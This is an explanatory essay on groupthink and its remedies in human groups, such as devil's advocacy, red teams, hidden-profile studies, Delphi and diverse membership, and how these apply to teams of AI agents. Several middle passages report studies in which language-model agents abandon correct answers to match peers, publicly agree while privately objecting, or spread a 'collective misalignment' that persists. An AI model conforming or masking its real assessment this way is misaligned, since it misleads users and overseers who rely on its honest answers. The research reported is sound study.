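# Structured dissent and model diversity as remedies for groupthink in teams of AI agents

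## What is groupthink, and can a team of AI agents have it?

Groupthink happens when a group makes a poor decision because agreement crowds out criticism. Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist, gave the word its present meaning in the early 1970s, when he used it to explain a series of disasters in American foreign policy. Organizations have since adopted precautions against it, such as a devil's advocate who must argue the other side, a red team that attacks the plan from outside, analysts who work in parallel without comparing notes, and members with different backgrounds. Developers now often have several AI models work together on a task, and they have adopted the same precautions. A team of AI models can go wrong in at least two quite different ways, and whether the precautions help depends on which problem it has.

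### Janis's theory

According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, the idea came to Janis during a seminar on small groups. Janis had been reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-sponsored landing of anti-Castro rebels in Cuba in 1961, and wondered how President Kennedy's able advisers could have accepted such a weak plan. Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the war in Vietnam seemed to show the same habits. Janis's 1972 definition, which the management scholars Aldag and Fuller (1993) quote in *Beyond Fiasco*, describes a cohesive group whose members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action."

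Janis's *Group think* distinguishes groupthink from staying silent for fear of the boss. As a group grows closer, members should become less likely to hide doubts deliberately to avoid punishment, but groupthink should become more common because members have adopted the group's norms and stop looking for faults without deciding to.

Janis thought that a fairly high level of cohesion was necessary for groupthink but did not suffice. Faults in the group's structure had to add to it (isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favorite, no habit of methodical procedure, members with much the same background and ideology), or else a stressful situation, such as an outside threat with little hope of a better plan than the leader's. From these conditions Janis expected eight symptoms:

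- an illusion that the group is invulnerable
- an unquestioned belief in its morality
- shared rationalizations that explain warnings away
- stereotypes of opponents
- pressure on anyone who dissents
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- "mindguards," members who appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information out

The group then considers few alternatives, searches badly for information and makes no contingency plan.

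Janis based his remedies on this diagnosis. Every member should act as a critical evaluator and always be invited to air doubts. The leader should withhold their own view at the start. Separate groups should work on the same question in parallel. Members should discuss the group's reasoning with trusted colleagues, and outside experts should come to meetings and challenge it. Members should take turns as devil's advocate, arguing against the group's view whatever they believe. Once the group reaches a consensus, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to reconsider it. Janis cautioned that these remedies were hypothetical, but institutions adopted many of them. The US Army started using red teams, and the CIA set up "alternative analysis" teams after a presidential commission blamed groupthink, among other causes, for the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

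### How the theory has held up

Groupthink has done badly as a theory. Aldag and Fuller reviewed two decades of work and found that no study had tested the full model and none had produced results wholly consistent with it. Most of the support came from researchers studying fiascoes after the fact, without comparing them to decisions that went well. Cohesion, the central variable, did not have the effect Janis expected. In one 1977 experiment, teams with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader pressed for a particular decision, but whether the members already knew each other made no difference. The role of directive leadership has the most consistent support, but even that is partly true by definition, since a leader who closes off discussion will get less of it.

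Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Few of the experiments among them documented the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to produce. *Alive and well after 25 years*, a review friendlier to the theory, found hundreds of publications that cite it but only tens that report a study of it. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a 2000 study in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two results came out as predicted, and seven were significantly in the opposite direction. Most of the experiments gave students invented problems, so they are weak evidence about how a cabinet behaves in a crisis, and the full theory is left without good evidence.

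The looser idea that groups lean too heavily on agreement survives. Aldag points out that it predates Janis's work. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave up correct judgments about the length of a line after hearing a unanimous group choose the wrong one. Only this looser idea could apply to software, since it doesn't require *esprit de corps* or belief in the group's morality.

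### Agents, votes and debates

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage word by word, then trained further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, often with tools and a memory of its work. An agent team is a group of agents that work on the same task and can read at least some of each other's output.

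The simplest way to get one answer from several agents is a majority vote, in which each agent answers alone and the most common answer wins. Multi-agent debate adds discussion. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol that much later work adapts. In the first round, each agent answers separately. The program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's context, the text from which the model writes its next reply, and asks for an updated response. This can repeat for any number of rounds.

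Their example is a math problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round one, the first agent wrongly guesses 225 gems, while the second gets 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In round two, the first agent reads the second's working and accepts that there are 140 rubies, but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. The second keeps its answer, and in round three both say 595. On a set of arithmetic problems, three agents that debated for two rounds got 81.8% right, against 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one agent. The model was the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the scores are out of date. The comparison is also somewhat limited because the debate used more computation than the vote.

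Debate should help most when agents know different things. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option, while facts known to only one member each favor the right one. Suppose everyone on a hiring panel has read the same glowing reference for a candidate, but only one panelist knows it is forged. The panel will choose well only if that panelist speaks up and the others trust that person over their existing agreement.

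### Two ways for a team to be wrong

Three agents working on the earlier treasure chest problem can all end up with the same wrong answer, 665, in different ways. In one run, an agent correctly calculates 595 but changes its answer to 665 after reading the other two agents' answers. Those two had doubled the number of diamonds instead of the number of rubies. In another run, all three agents make that mistake before seeing any of the others' work.

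The first team had the right answer but lost it through conformity, which is when an agent adopts the majority's answer because it is the majority's answer. The second team never had the right answer because of a shared error, which is when several agents make the same mistake, whether or not they have talked. The discussion may look equally careful in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what each agent answered before it read the others' answers. In the hidden profile, the panelists who trust the forged reference start with a shared error, and conformity can then keep the one useful fact from affecting the group's answer.

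A model has no career or friendships to protect, and most of Janis's eight symptoms have no clear counterpart in it, so the reason it would conform is not obvious. Training is one likely cause. Du and colleagues found their agents relatively "agreeable" and suspected that this came from tuning models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. When they used prompts that made agents more stubborn, the debates ran longer and the final answers improved.

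The other cause is that a model sees its peers' answers. It writes its reply from everything in its context, so a statement that four peers chose B competes with what the model learned about the question in training. Deferring to peers can be reasonable, because their answers are evidence. Psychologists call this informational influence and distinguish it from normative influence, where someone goes along to keep the peace. Models may show both. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used tasks designed to separate the two and found signs of normative influence in up to five of six models. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private objection went along with the group in public. Removing an instruction to fit in reduced conformity by about 14 points but did not eliminate it. The agents also underestimated how many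 others privately objected, by 14 to 38 points depending on the model, which resembles Janis's illusion of unanimity.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) provide the best recent measurement of conformity in leading models. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sentences with a missing word, such as one calling a plain-looking soup "surprisingly ___", and asked each model 100 times to see which words it favored. Then they offered a choice of words, first without other answers and then with the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants, all of whom picked the word the model had chosen less often. When the model had used both words unprompted, the share of replies with the group's word rose by 22 points with one participant and by 49 with ten, and nearly all of the increase occurred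 by five. The group had no effect when its word changed the meaning of the sentence. So a majority moves these models mainly among answers they already find plausible, but the errors that matter in a team are usually plausible too. A missing word also has no single right answer, so the experiment cannot show how much conformity reduces accuracy.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) on questions with known answers. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that four peers agreed on a different, wrong answer. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam and 71.0% on short factual questions, which a model can only answer from memory. Between 84% and 89% of the abandoned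 answers changed to exactly what the peers had said, so the changes were not random. Some of the abandoned answers had been lucky guesses, but even when a model had kept its correct exam answer against one wrong peer, it abandoned that answer about a seventh of the time when four peers disagreed.

Conformity rates vary a great deal with the setup. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. It found 13.3% conformity, which fell to 6.7% when the models reasoned step by step before answering. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found 62.9% with four small models, with individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. All of these studies scripted the peers, so I would trust them more as evidence that the effect exists, and of its direction, than as estimates of its rate in a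 working team.

Conformity can also persist after the agents that caused it are gone. In one experiment in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a population of 50 ordinary agents, waited for the majority view to flip, and then removed the 35. The population kept the new view. Each ordinary agent gave acceptable answers when questioned alone, so testing agents individually would have missed the problem.

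A shared error, by contrast, is present in each agent alone and can arise without any conversation. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives clear examples. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game, 30 agents on the same model started work at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop." In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

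Anthropic discusses these cases under the heading of conformity, but copying is a poor explanation for most of them, because agents that start together have had little chance to read each other's work and agents in separate runs have had none. Anthropic attributes the cases to agents being "low variance", meaning that only the model, the context and the surrounding software distinguish one agent from another. Where these match, the agents' choices tend to match too. Matching branch names or titles are not mistakes, but bad decisions could repeat in the same way. Researchers can measure this as error correlation, which is how much more often two agents fail on the same items than chance would predict. Anthropic expects agents out in the world to differ more than these did, because their contexts will differ and they will not all be Claude.

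### Which remedy for which failure

Most of Janis's remedies limit the influence that members have on one another. Their counterparts in agent teams inherit that aim.

| Remedy in human groups | Counterpart in agent teams | Failure it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Every member a critical evaluator | Instructions to look for faults before agreeing | Conformity |
| Leader withholds a view | Coordinating agent hands out the task without its own answer | Conformity |
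| Parallel groups | Separate drafts, which agents compare only at the end | Conformity |
| Devil's advocate | Agent with orders to argue against the majority | Conformity |
| Outside experts, red teams | Reviewer agent that looks for faults in finished work | Shared error, if the reviewer knows or can check something the team cannot |
| Members of different backgrounds | Mixed team, whose agents run on different models | Shared error |

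Separate drafts would have kept one agent from giving up 595, but they don't help when three agents each double the diamonds on their own. A devil's advocate on the same model might attack 665 and still miss the reason it is wrong. A reviewer on the same model that only rereads the working may well double the diamonds too, but a reviewer that can run a test on the result has information the other agents lacked. A mixed team is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses shared error, and it assumes that models from different developers make different mistakes.

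## Which remedies have worked in human groups?

Psychologists and management researchers have tested these remedies on people for more than fifty years. Most of the experiments used students and lasted an afternoon, and they measured different things, from the number of ideas on a list to whether a committee picked the right pilot. A remedy can make a group talk longer or think of more options without making its decision right.

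### The assigned critic

The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church who argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church created the position in 1587 and abolished it in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Management researchers turned the role into a procedure for committees. Part of the group writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it. Another member or subgroup then attacks both, without having to propose an alternative, and the first part revises the recommendation. The two sides repeat this until both can accept the result.

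Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed in 1969, requires more work from the critics than devil's advocacy does. They must work out a set of assumptions that contradicts the original plan's assumptions and build a rival plan on it. Suppose a company wants to launch a cheap phone and assumes that competitors will not change their prices. A devil's advocate would point out that nobody has checked this. Under dialectical inquiry, the critics would assume a price war and propose a plan for it, perhaps a more expensive phone with a long warranty. The two sides then debate, agree on which assumptions they believe, and base the final plan on those.

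Later researchers usually start from a 1986 comparison by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan. Groups of MBA students analyzed a business case by devil's advocacy, by dialectical inquiry, or by talking until they reached a consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both conflict methods above those from consensus, and the assumptions from dialectical inquiry above those from devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not.

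One weakness is that judges decided what counted as a good plan. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, tried to avoid this by repeating the design with a computerized business game, played by 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry budgeted more for plants and research than the other groups did. Their members were also more satisfied than members of consensus groups, contrary to the 1986 result. Chanin and Simko treat those budgets as a sign of long-range planning, but a bigger budget doesn't show that the company did better. The study also had only four student groups and two manager groups per method, so this is weak support.

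The literature as a whole favors using assigned critics. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since Mason's and found that case and field studies in organizations favor dialectical inquiry, while experiments favor devil's advocacy. One difference is that managers led the process in the organizations but not in the experiments. The case studies also usually lack a comparison group, so I would give the experiments more weight.

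How much a critic appears to help depends on what the critic is compared with. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, note that both techniques had improved on "expert-based approaches," in which decision makers receive a recommendation and nobody argues with it. That improvement could mean only that some criticism is better than none, so it leaves open whether an assigned critic is as good as someone who actually disagrees.

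### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has argued for years that it matters whether a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health published a first-person account of two of the experiments behind this view. In the first, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each had to choose the victim's compensation from eight brackets that rose in steps of $75,000. As pretests had predicted, everyone started low, below $150,000. The messages that participants saw from the others were preprogrammed. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments in the last two conditions were identical.

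Afterward participants listed their thoughts about the case. People who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what others had said, and considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending the position they already held. They seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right, which is the opposite of what the technique is meant to do.

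In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the devil's advocate more effective by making the role as sincere as possible. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed the same dissenting script in every condition. In one condition the accomplice simply disagreed. In the other three the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the accomplice's real view, knew that it was the opposite of the script, or knew that it matched the script. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the plain dissenter increased the number and creativity of the solutions. The devil's advocate whose real view was known to match the script did no better than the other two.

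The speaker's words and beliefs were the same in both cases, and only the assignment differed. One explanation in the first-person account is that people don't really engage with someone who is playing a part, because they know they can't change that person's mind. If that is right, the problem lies in how the audience hears the argument.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, raise two doubts about such evidence. More creative solutions may not be better, and reading a dissenting opinion alone is not the same as arguing with a dissenter in a group. An earlier experiment answers the second doubt. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed groups of three from 201 employees and managers. In some groups all members already preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed.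 Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favor, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than the devil's advocate did. But this experiment also measured a step in the decision process, not the quality of the decision.

The two kinds of dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less prone to keep putting money into a losing course of action when their members had started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate.

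Assigned critics did well in the 1986 experiment and badly in Nemeth's, probably in part because the procedures differed. In the management version, the group has to answer the critique and rewrite the plan, whereas Nemeth's devil's advocate only added comments that the others were free to discount. The benefit may come more from the forced revision than from the critic's role.

### Disagreement when members know different things

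Hidden-profile tasks give a better test because they have a right answer. Later studies followed the design of *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A.

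Other groups received the same facts in pieces. Each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and no two members saw the same good ones. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. Members could have reassembled the full profiles by telling each other what they had read. Across the two versions, only 18% of groups chose A. In the version that favored B, discussion raised the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

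Stasser and Titus blame two biases in what people say. Members mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up because more people can mention them. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one member has a 30% chance of coming up, compared with 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, for a fact known to all four. The discussion favors shared facts even though no one in this example is afraid to speak or defers to anyone.

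They expected disagreement to help, so in the other version they arranged the facts to split the members between B and C. Of those groups, 12% chose A, against 24% of the groups whose facts all pointed to B. The difference was not significant, but it was the opposite of what they expected. All seven groups that chose A had, by chance, at least two members who preferred A from the start.

Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement indirectly, through the facts they handed out, but people's preferences followed those facts only loosely. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead sorted people into groups by the preferences they had written down. They also offered four options. A 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers had given three-person groups only three options, so whenever all the members disagreed, one of them had to hold the right answer, and nobody could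 tell whether the disagreement or the right answer had helped.

In one experiment, 135 groups of three chose an airline pilot to hire from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member's file listed only some of these points: three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

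| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had the full files | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The most important result, in the second row, is that disagreement helped even though nobody began with the right answer. It helped by making groups work harder. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups without it. One unanimous group mentioned no facts. Its members compared preferences, saw that they matched and made the appointment. The degree of disagreement made no difference to the outcome, so groups with a single dissenter did as well as those in which three people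 had three different favorites.

The gain from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance, and about three-quarters of the groups with the higher rate still hired the wrong pilot. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign who would prefer C. People who saw C's merits from a misleading file may have been better judges, which would inflate the 62%. This problem doesn't affect the first two rows, where no one preferred C. Participants also knew that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them held unique facts, an advantage few real committees have.

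An assigned role may bring out some of the same facts. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a devil's advocate improved the decisions of hidden-profile teams but increased personal friction. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that an advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more of the facts that only one member held, but also more of the facts that everyone knew.

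In both experiments, the group's members already had the facts that could correct their mistake. When a group starts with the same wrong preference, disagreement can correct it if it leads people back to evidence they have but haven't used. If all three members had read the same misleading file, arguing would not have shown them that C had seven good points.

### Red teams and rival analysts

A red team usually takes a finished or nearly finished plan, either attacks it or responds as an opponent would, and reports to someone above the planners. Its members are assigned critics who are also independent, since they have no stake in the plan and didn't attend the meetings that produced it. They may also know things the planners don't.

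The most famous trial of structured dissent took place in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the CIA's annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too complacent. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let outsiders examine the same classified evidence. The CIA's analysts became Team A, and the outsiders became Team B, which had three panels on Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated the Soviet drive for superiority and that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

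Much of its detail was wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, writing about the declassified report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993, pointed out that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. The panel also found no evidence of a new kind of Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that one might exist anyway. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernize. So the official analysts' estimates were too high, and the outsiders who were supposed to correct them made even higher ones.

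Defenders of Team B reply that it asked a good question. Pipes accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and analysts with similar training could easily miss such an assumption. But the organizers had picked the panel's members because they took a gloomier view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. The panel was therefore more likely to notice where the CIA had understated the Soviet threat than where it had exaggerated it. The government could also learn little from the panel's verdict, because the choice of members had largely settled it in advance.

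One episode can't show whether red teams work in general, and better evidence is scarce. Intelligence agencies now teach red teaming as one of several "structured analytic techniques," along with devil's advocacy and comparing rival hypotheses. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND, found that the agencies had adopted these techniques without systematically checking whether they improved analysis. In a small pilot review, intelligence reports that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports on the same subjects. This is encouraging, but a report that considers more outcomes can still favor the wrong one.

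At least one controlled trial has tested a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst scores every piece of evidence against every explanation. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known statistical answer and had some of them use the method. It had mixed effects on their tendency to favor their first guess, and it may have increased error.

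It is hard to tell whether red teams work, partly because a plan can be carried out only once. If a red team persuades a general to change a plan and the operation succeeds, nobody finds out how the old plan would have done. This makes it hard to check stories that a red team prevented a disaster, or would have if people had listened.

### Working alone first

The case for working alone is stronger, at least for producing ideas. In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularized brainstorming, in which a group calls out ideas and holds back criticism. He believed that people would think of more ideas together. Researchers tested this by comparing brainstorming groups with nominal groups, in which the same number of people work in separate rooms and the experimenter combines their lists and removes duplicates.

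Brainstorming groups usually think of fewer ideas than nominal groups, in which the same number of people work alone and their ideas are pooled. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments in 1987 and found that the nominal groups had done better in 18 of them. Their own experiments showed that the main cause was that only one person can talk at a time, while fear of criticism and free riding explained little. In the decisive experiment, people sat in separate rooms with signal lights. Those who could speak only while nobody else was speaking produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked, even when they could not hear one another.

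Nominal groups reliably produce more ideas than interacting groups, but groupthink is about choosing badly among ideas. Nominal groups also produce more good ideas, because they produce more ideas overall. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) asked both kinds of groups to pick their best ideas. The nominal groups had more good ideas to choose from, but their picks were no better.

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep people's judgments independent while letting them learn from one another. A coordinator sends each expert the same questions, usually asking for a number such as a date or a cost. The experts answer separately, and the coordinator sends back a summary, typically the median and the middle half of the answers, sometimes with the reasons given for extreme answers. The experts then revise their answers, and after a few rounds the median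 becomes the group's answer. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to the most senior person or defend an earlier position in public.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early Delphi trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last. There was no true answer to check against, so the trial couldn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate as they converged. Rowe and Wright (1999) collected studies that did have true answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of people's separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that met and talked, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Most of the studies were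 small, and their procedures varied widely.

Showing people each other's answers may not make a group more accurate. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures and the length of a border, and paid them for accuracy. Each student estimated the same quantity five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw the group's average, and some saw every individual estimate. Students who received information moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average did not get reliably closer to the truth. An outsider who saw only the later estimates might therefore have trusted the group more than it deserved.

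Simon Farrell replied the same year that the individual students had improved, since someone whose first guess is wild benefits from moving toward the average. He was right, and this matters if the goal is to help each person, but the group as a whole gains nothing when its members move toward an average it already had. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) later found that the average itself improved when everyone had equal influence, because people with accurate first guesses tended to revise less and so pulled the others toward them. When one person was much more visible than the rest, the group drifted toward that person's guess, whether or not it was good.

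### Members who are different

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a mathematical case for diverse membership in 2004. Their model has 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver searches for high values using a list of three step sizes. A solver with the list 2, 7, 11 looks two points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries seven and then eleven, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Team members take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement.

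Hong and Page scored every possible solver, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. The random team averaged about 94.5, and the team of the best about 92.6. The best solvers had similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places. A team of mediocre solvers with different lists usually included someone who could keep going. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability."

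The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized that reading in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She argued that the theorem is close to trivial once its assumptions are clear. It assumes that wherever the team gets stuck, someone in the population can find a way up, and that the team of the best solvers amounts to many copies of one solver, which will lose to a team guaranteed to include whoever is needed. She also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness in a search, not of diversity among people.

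A narrower claim for diversity still holds: adding other competent people to a team of top performers helps if the top performers fail in the same places and the others fail elsewhere. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested how much the advantage of diversity depends on the random landscape by smoothing it so that nearby points had similar values. This makes skill at one problem a better predictor of skill at the next. On smooth enough landscapes, the team of the best solvers did better. Real expertise usually carries over between similar problems, so the random ring probably favors diversity more than real problems do.

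In actual teams, diversity is only weakly related to performance. The largest meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* in 2024, pooled more than 600 reports. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal agreed to publish it based on its plan, before anyone knew the results. It looked separately at demographic diversity (such as age and nationality), job-related diversity (such as function and tenure) and cognitive diversity (such as personality and education). All three had positive average correlations with performance, but each was below 0.1, so each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The correlations were somewhat stronger for complex tasks and creative work.

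These results are mostly correlations, and the measures are crude. For example, whether two people hold the same degree may not show whether they reason alike. The right kind of difference could still bring a large benefit, but choosing people who differ on these measures has done little on average.

### An AI as the dissenter

A few experiments with human groups have used a language model as devil's advocate, a role it could play without risking anyone's friendships. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups had advice from an AI model that was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on Black defendants with few prior crimes. When a separate devil's advocate, running on GPT-3.5, questioned that advice and replied to members' arguments,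 groups relied on the advice more appropriately. When it challenged the majority of the group, it had no significant effect. The groups that did best with it also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior." Counterarguments from the AI made the atmosphere more flexible and members more satisfied. When the junior could also send objections privately for the AI to reword and post as its own, the junior took part more but felt less safe. This experiment measured how people felt about the discussion but not how good their decisions were.

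### What this predicts for agent teams

Some of these findings may not carry over to language models. For example, brainstorming fails in human groups mainly because people have trouble talking while others talk, and models don't have this problem. The rest of the human evidence suggests several hypotheses that experiments on agent teams can test.

- An agent with orders to disagree will produce more objections without much gain in accuracy. An agent that reached a different answer on its own will help more. Nemeth's audiences knew who was playing a role, and a program can hide this from the other agents. If that knowledge is what spoils assigned dissent, hiding it should restore the benefit.

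- Disagreement will help most when agents hold different facts, such as different documents or test results. When they have all read the same material and believe the same wrong thing, arguing will change little. It will help much more if at least one agent starts with the right answer, as it did for the groups that hired a pilot.

- A reviewer agent that has orders to be suspicious will find faults that aren't there, as Team B did, and will cause regressions, cases in which review turns a correct result into a wrong one. This will happen most often when the reviewer has no information that the author agent lacked.

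- Once agents read each other's answers, they will converge faster than they improve, and their agreement will look like better evidence than it is. Teams that collect separate answers first will lose less.

- Mixing models will bring a small gain on average, and a larger one where the models fail on different questions. Where one model is much better than the others, replacing copies of it with weaker models may make the team worse.

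- Some of the gain from any of these methods will come from extra work. The groups with disagreement talked for 11 minutes longer than the unanimous ones, and a debating team likewise generates more text than a single agent. The gain should shrink in a budget-matched comparison, in which both methods may generate the same number of answers.

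## When can dissent or diversity correct a team's error?

The experiments with people suggest that arguing helps most when someone in the group has a fact or a correct belief that the others lack. Mathematical models of voting and debate define that condition more precisely, and researchers have begun to test some of these models on teams of agents.

### Voting and independent mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known model of voting in 1785. Voters choose between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the right answer.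 More tosses make it likelier that most of them come up right.

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. The team is right 83.7% of the time, and a team of 15 would be right 95% of the time, even though the agents learn nothing from each other. If agents are usually wrong, voting makes the team less accurate than a single agent. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 31.7% of the time.

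Shared errors limit the gain. Suppose all five agents give the same answer on half of the questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they make independent mistakes as before. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, so testing the agents one by one would show no difference. But the majority's accuracy drops to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.837, or 76.8%. Additional agents help only with the questions they answer independently, so even an enormous team can't exceed 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1, or 85%.

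Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that a ceiling of this kind applies whenever all voters judge the same evidence. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and adding jurors adds no evidence. Voting cancels out individual jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence, but the majority of even a huge jury can be right only about as often as the evidence points to the truth. Similarly, if ten agents read the same faulty document, adding an eleventh agent won't help much, but giving the team a second document might.

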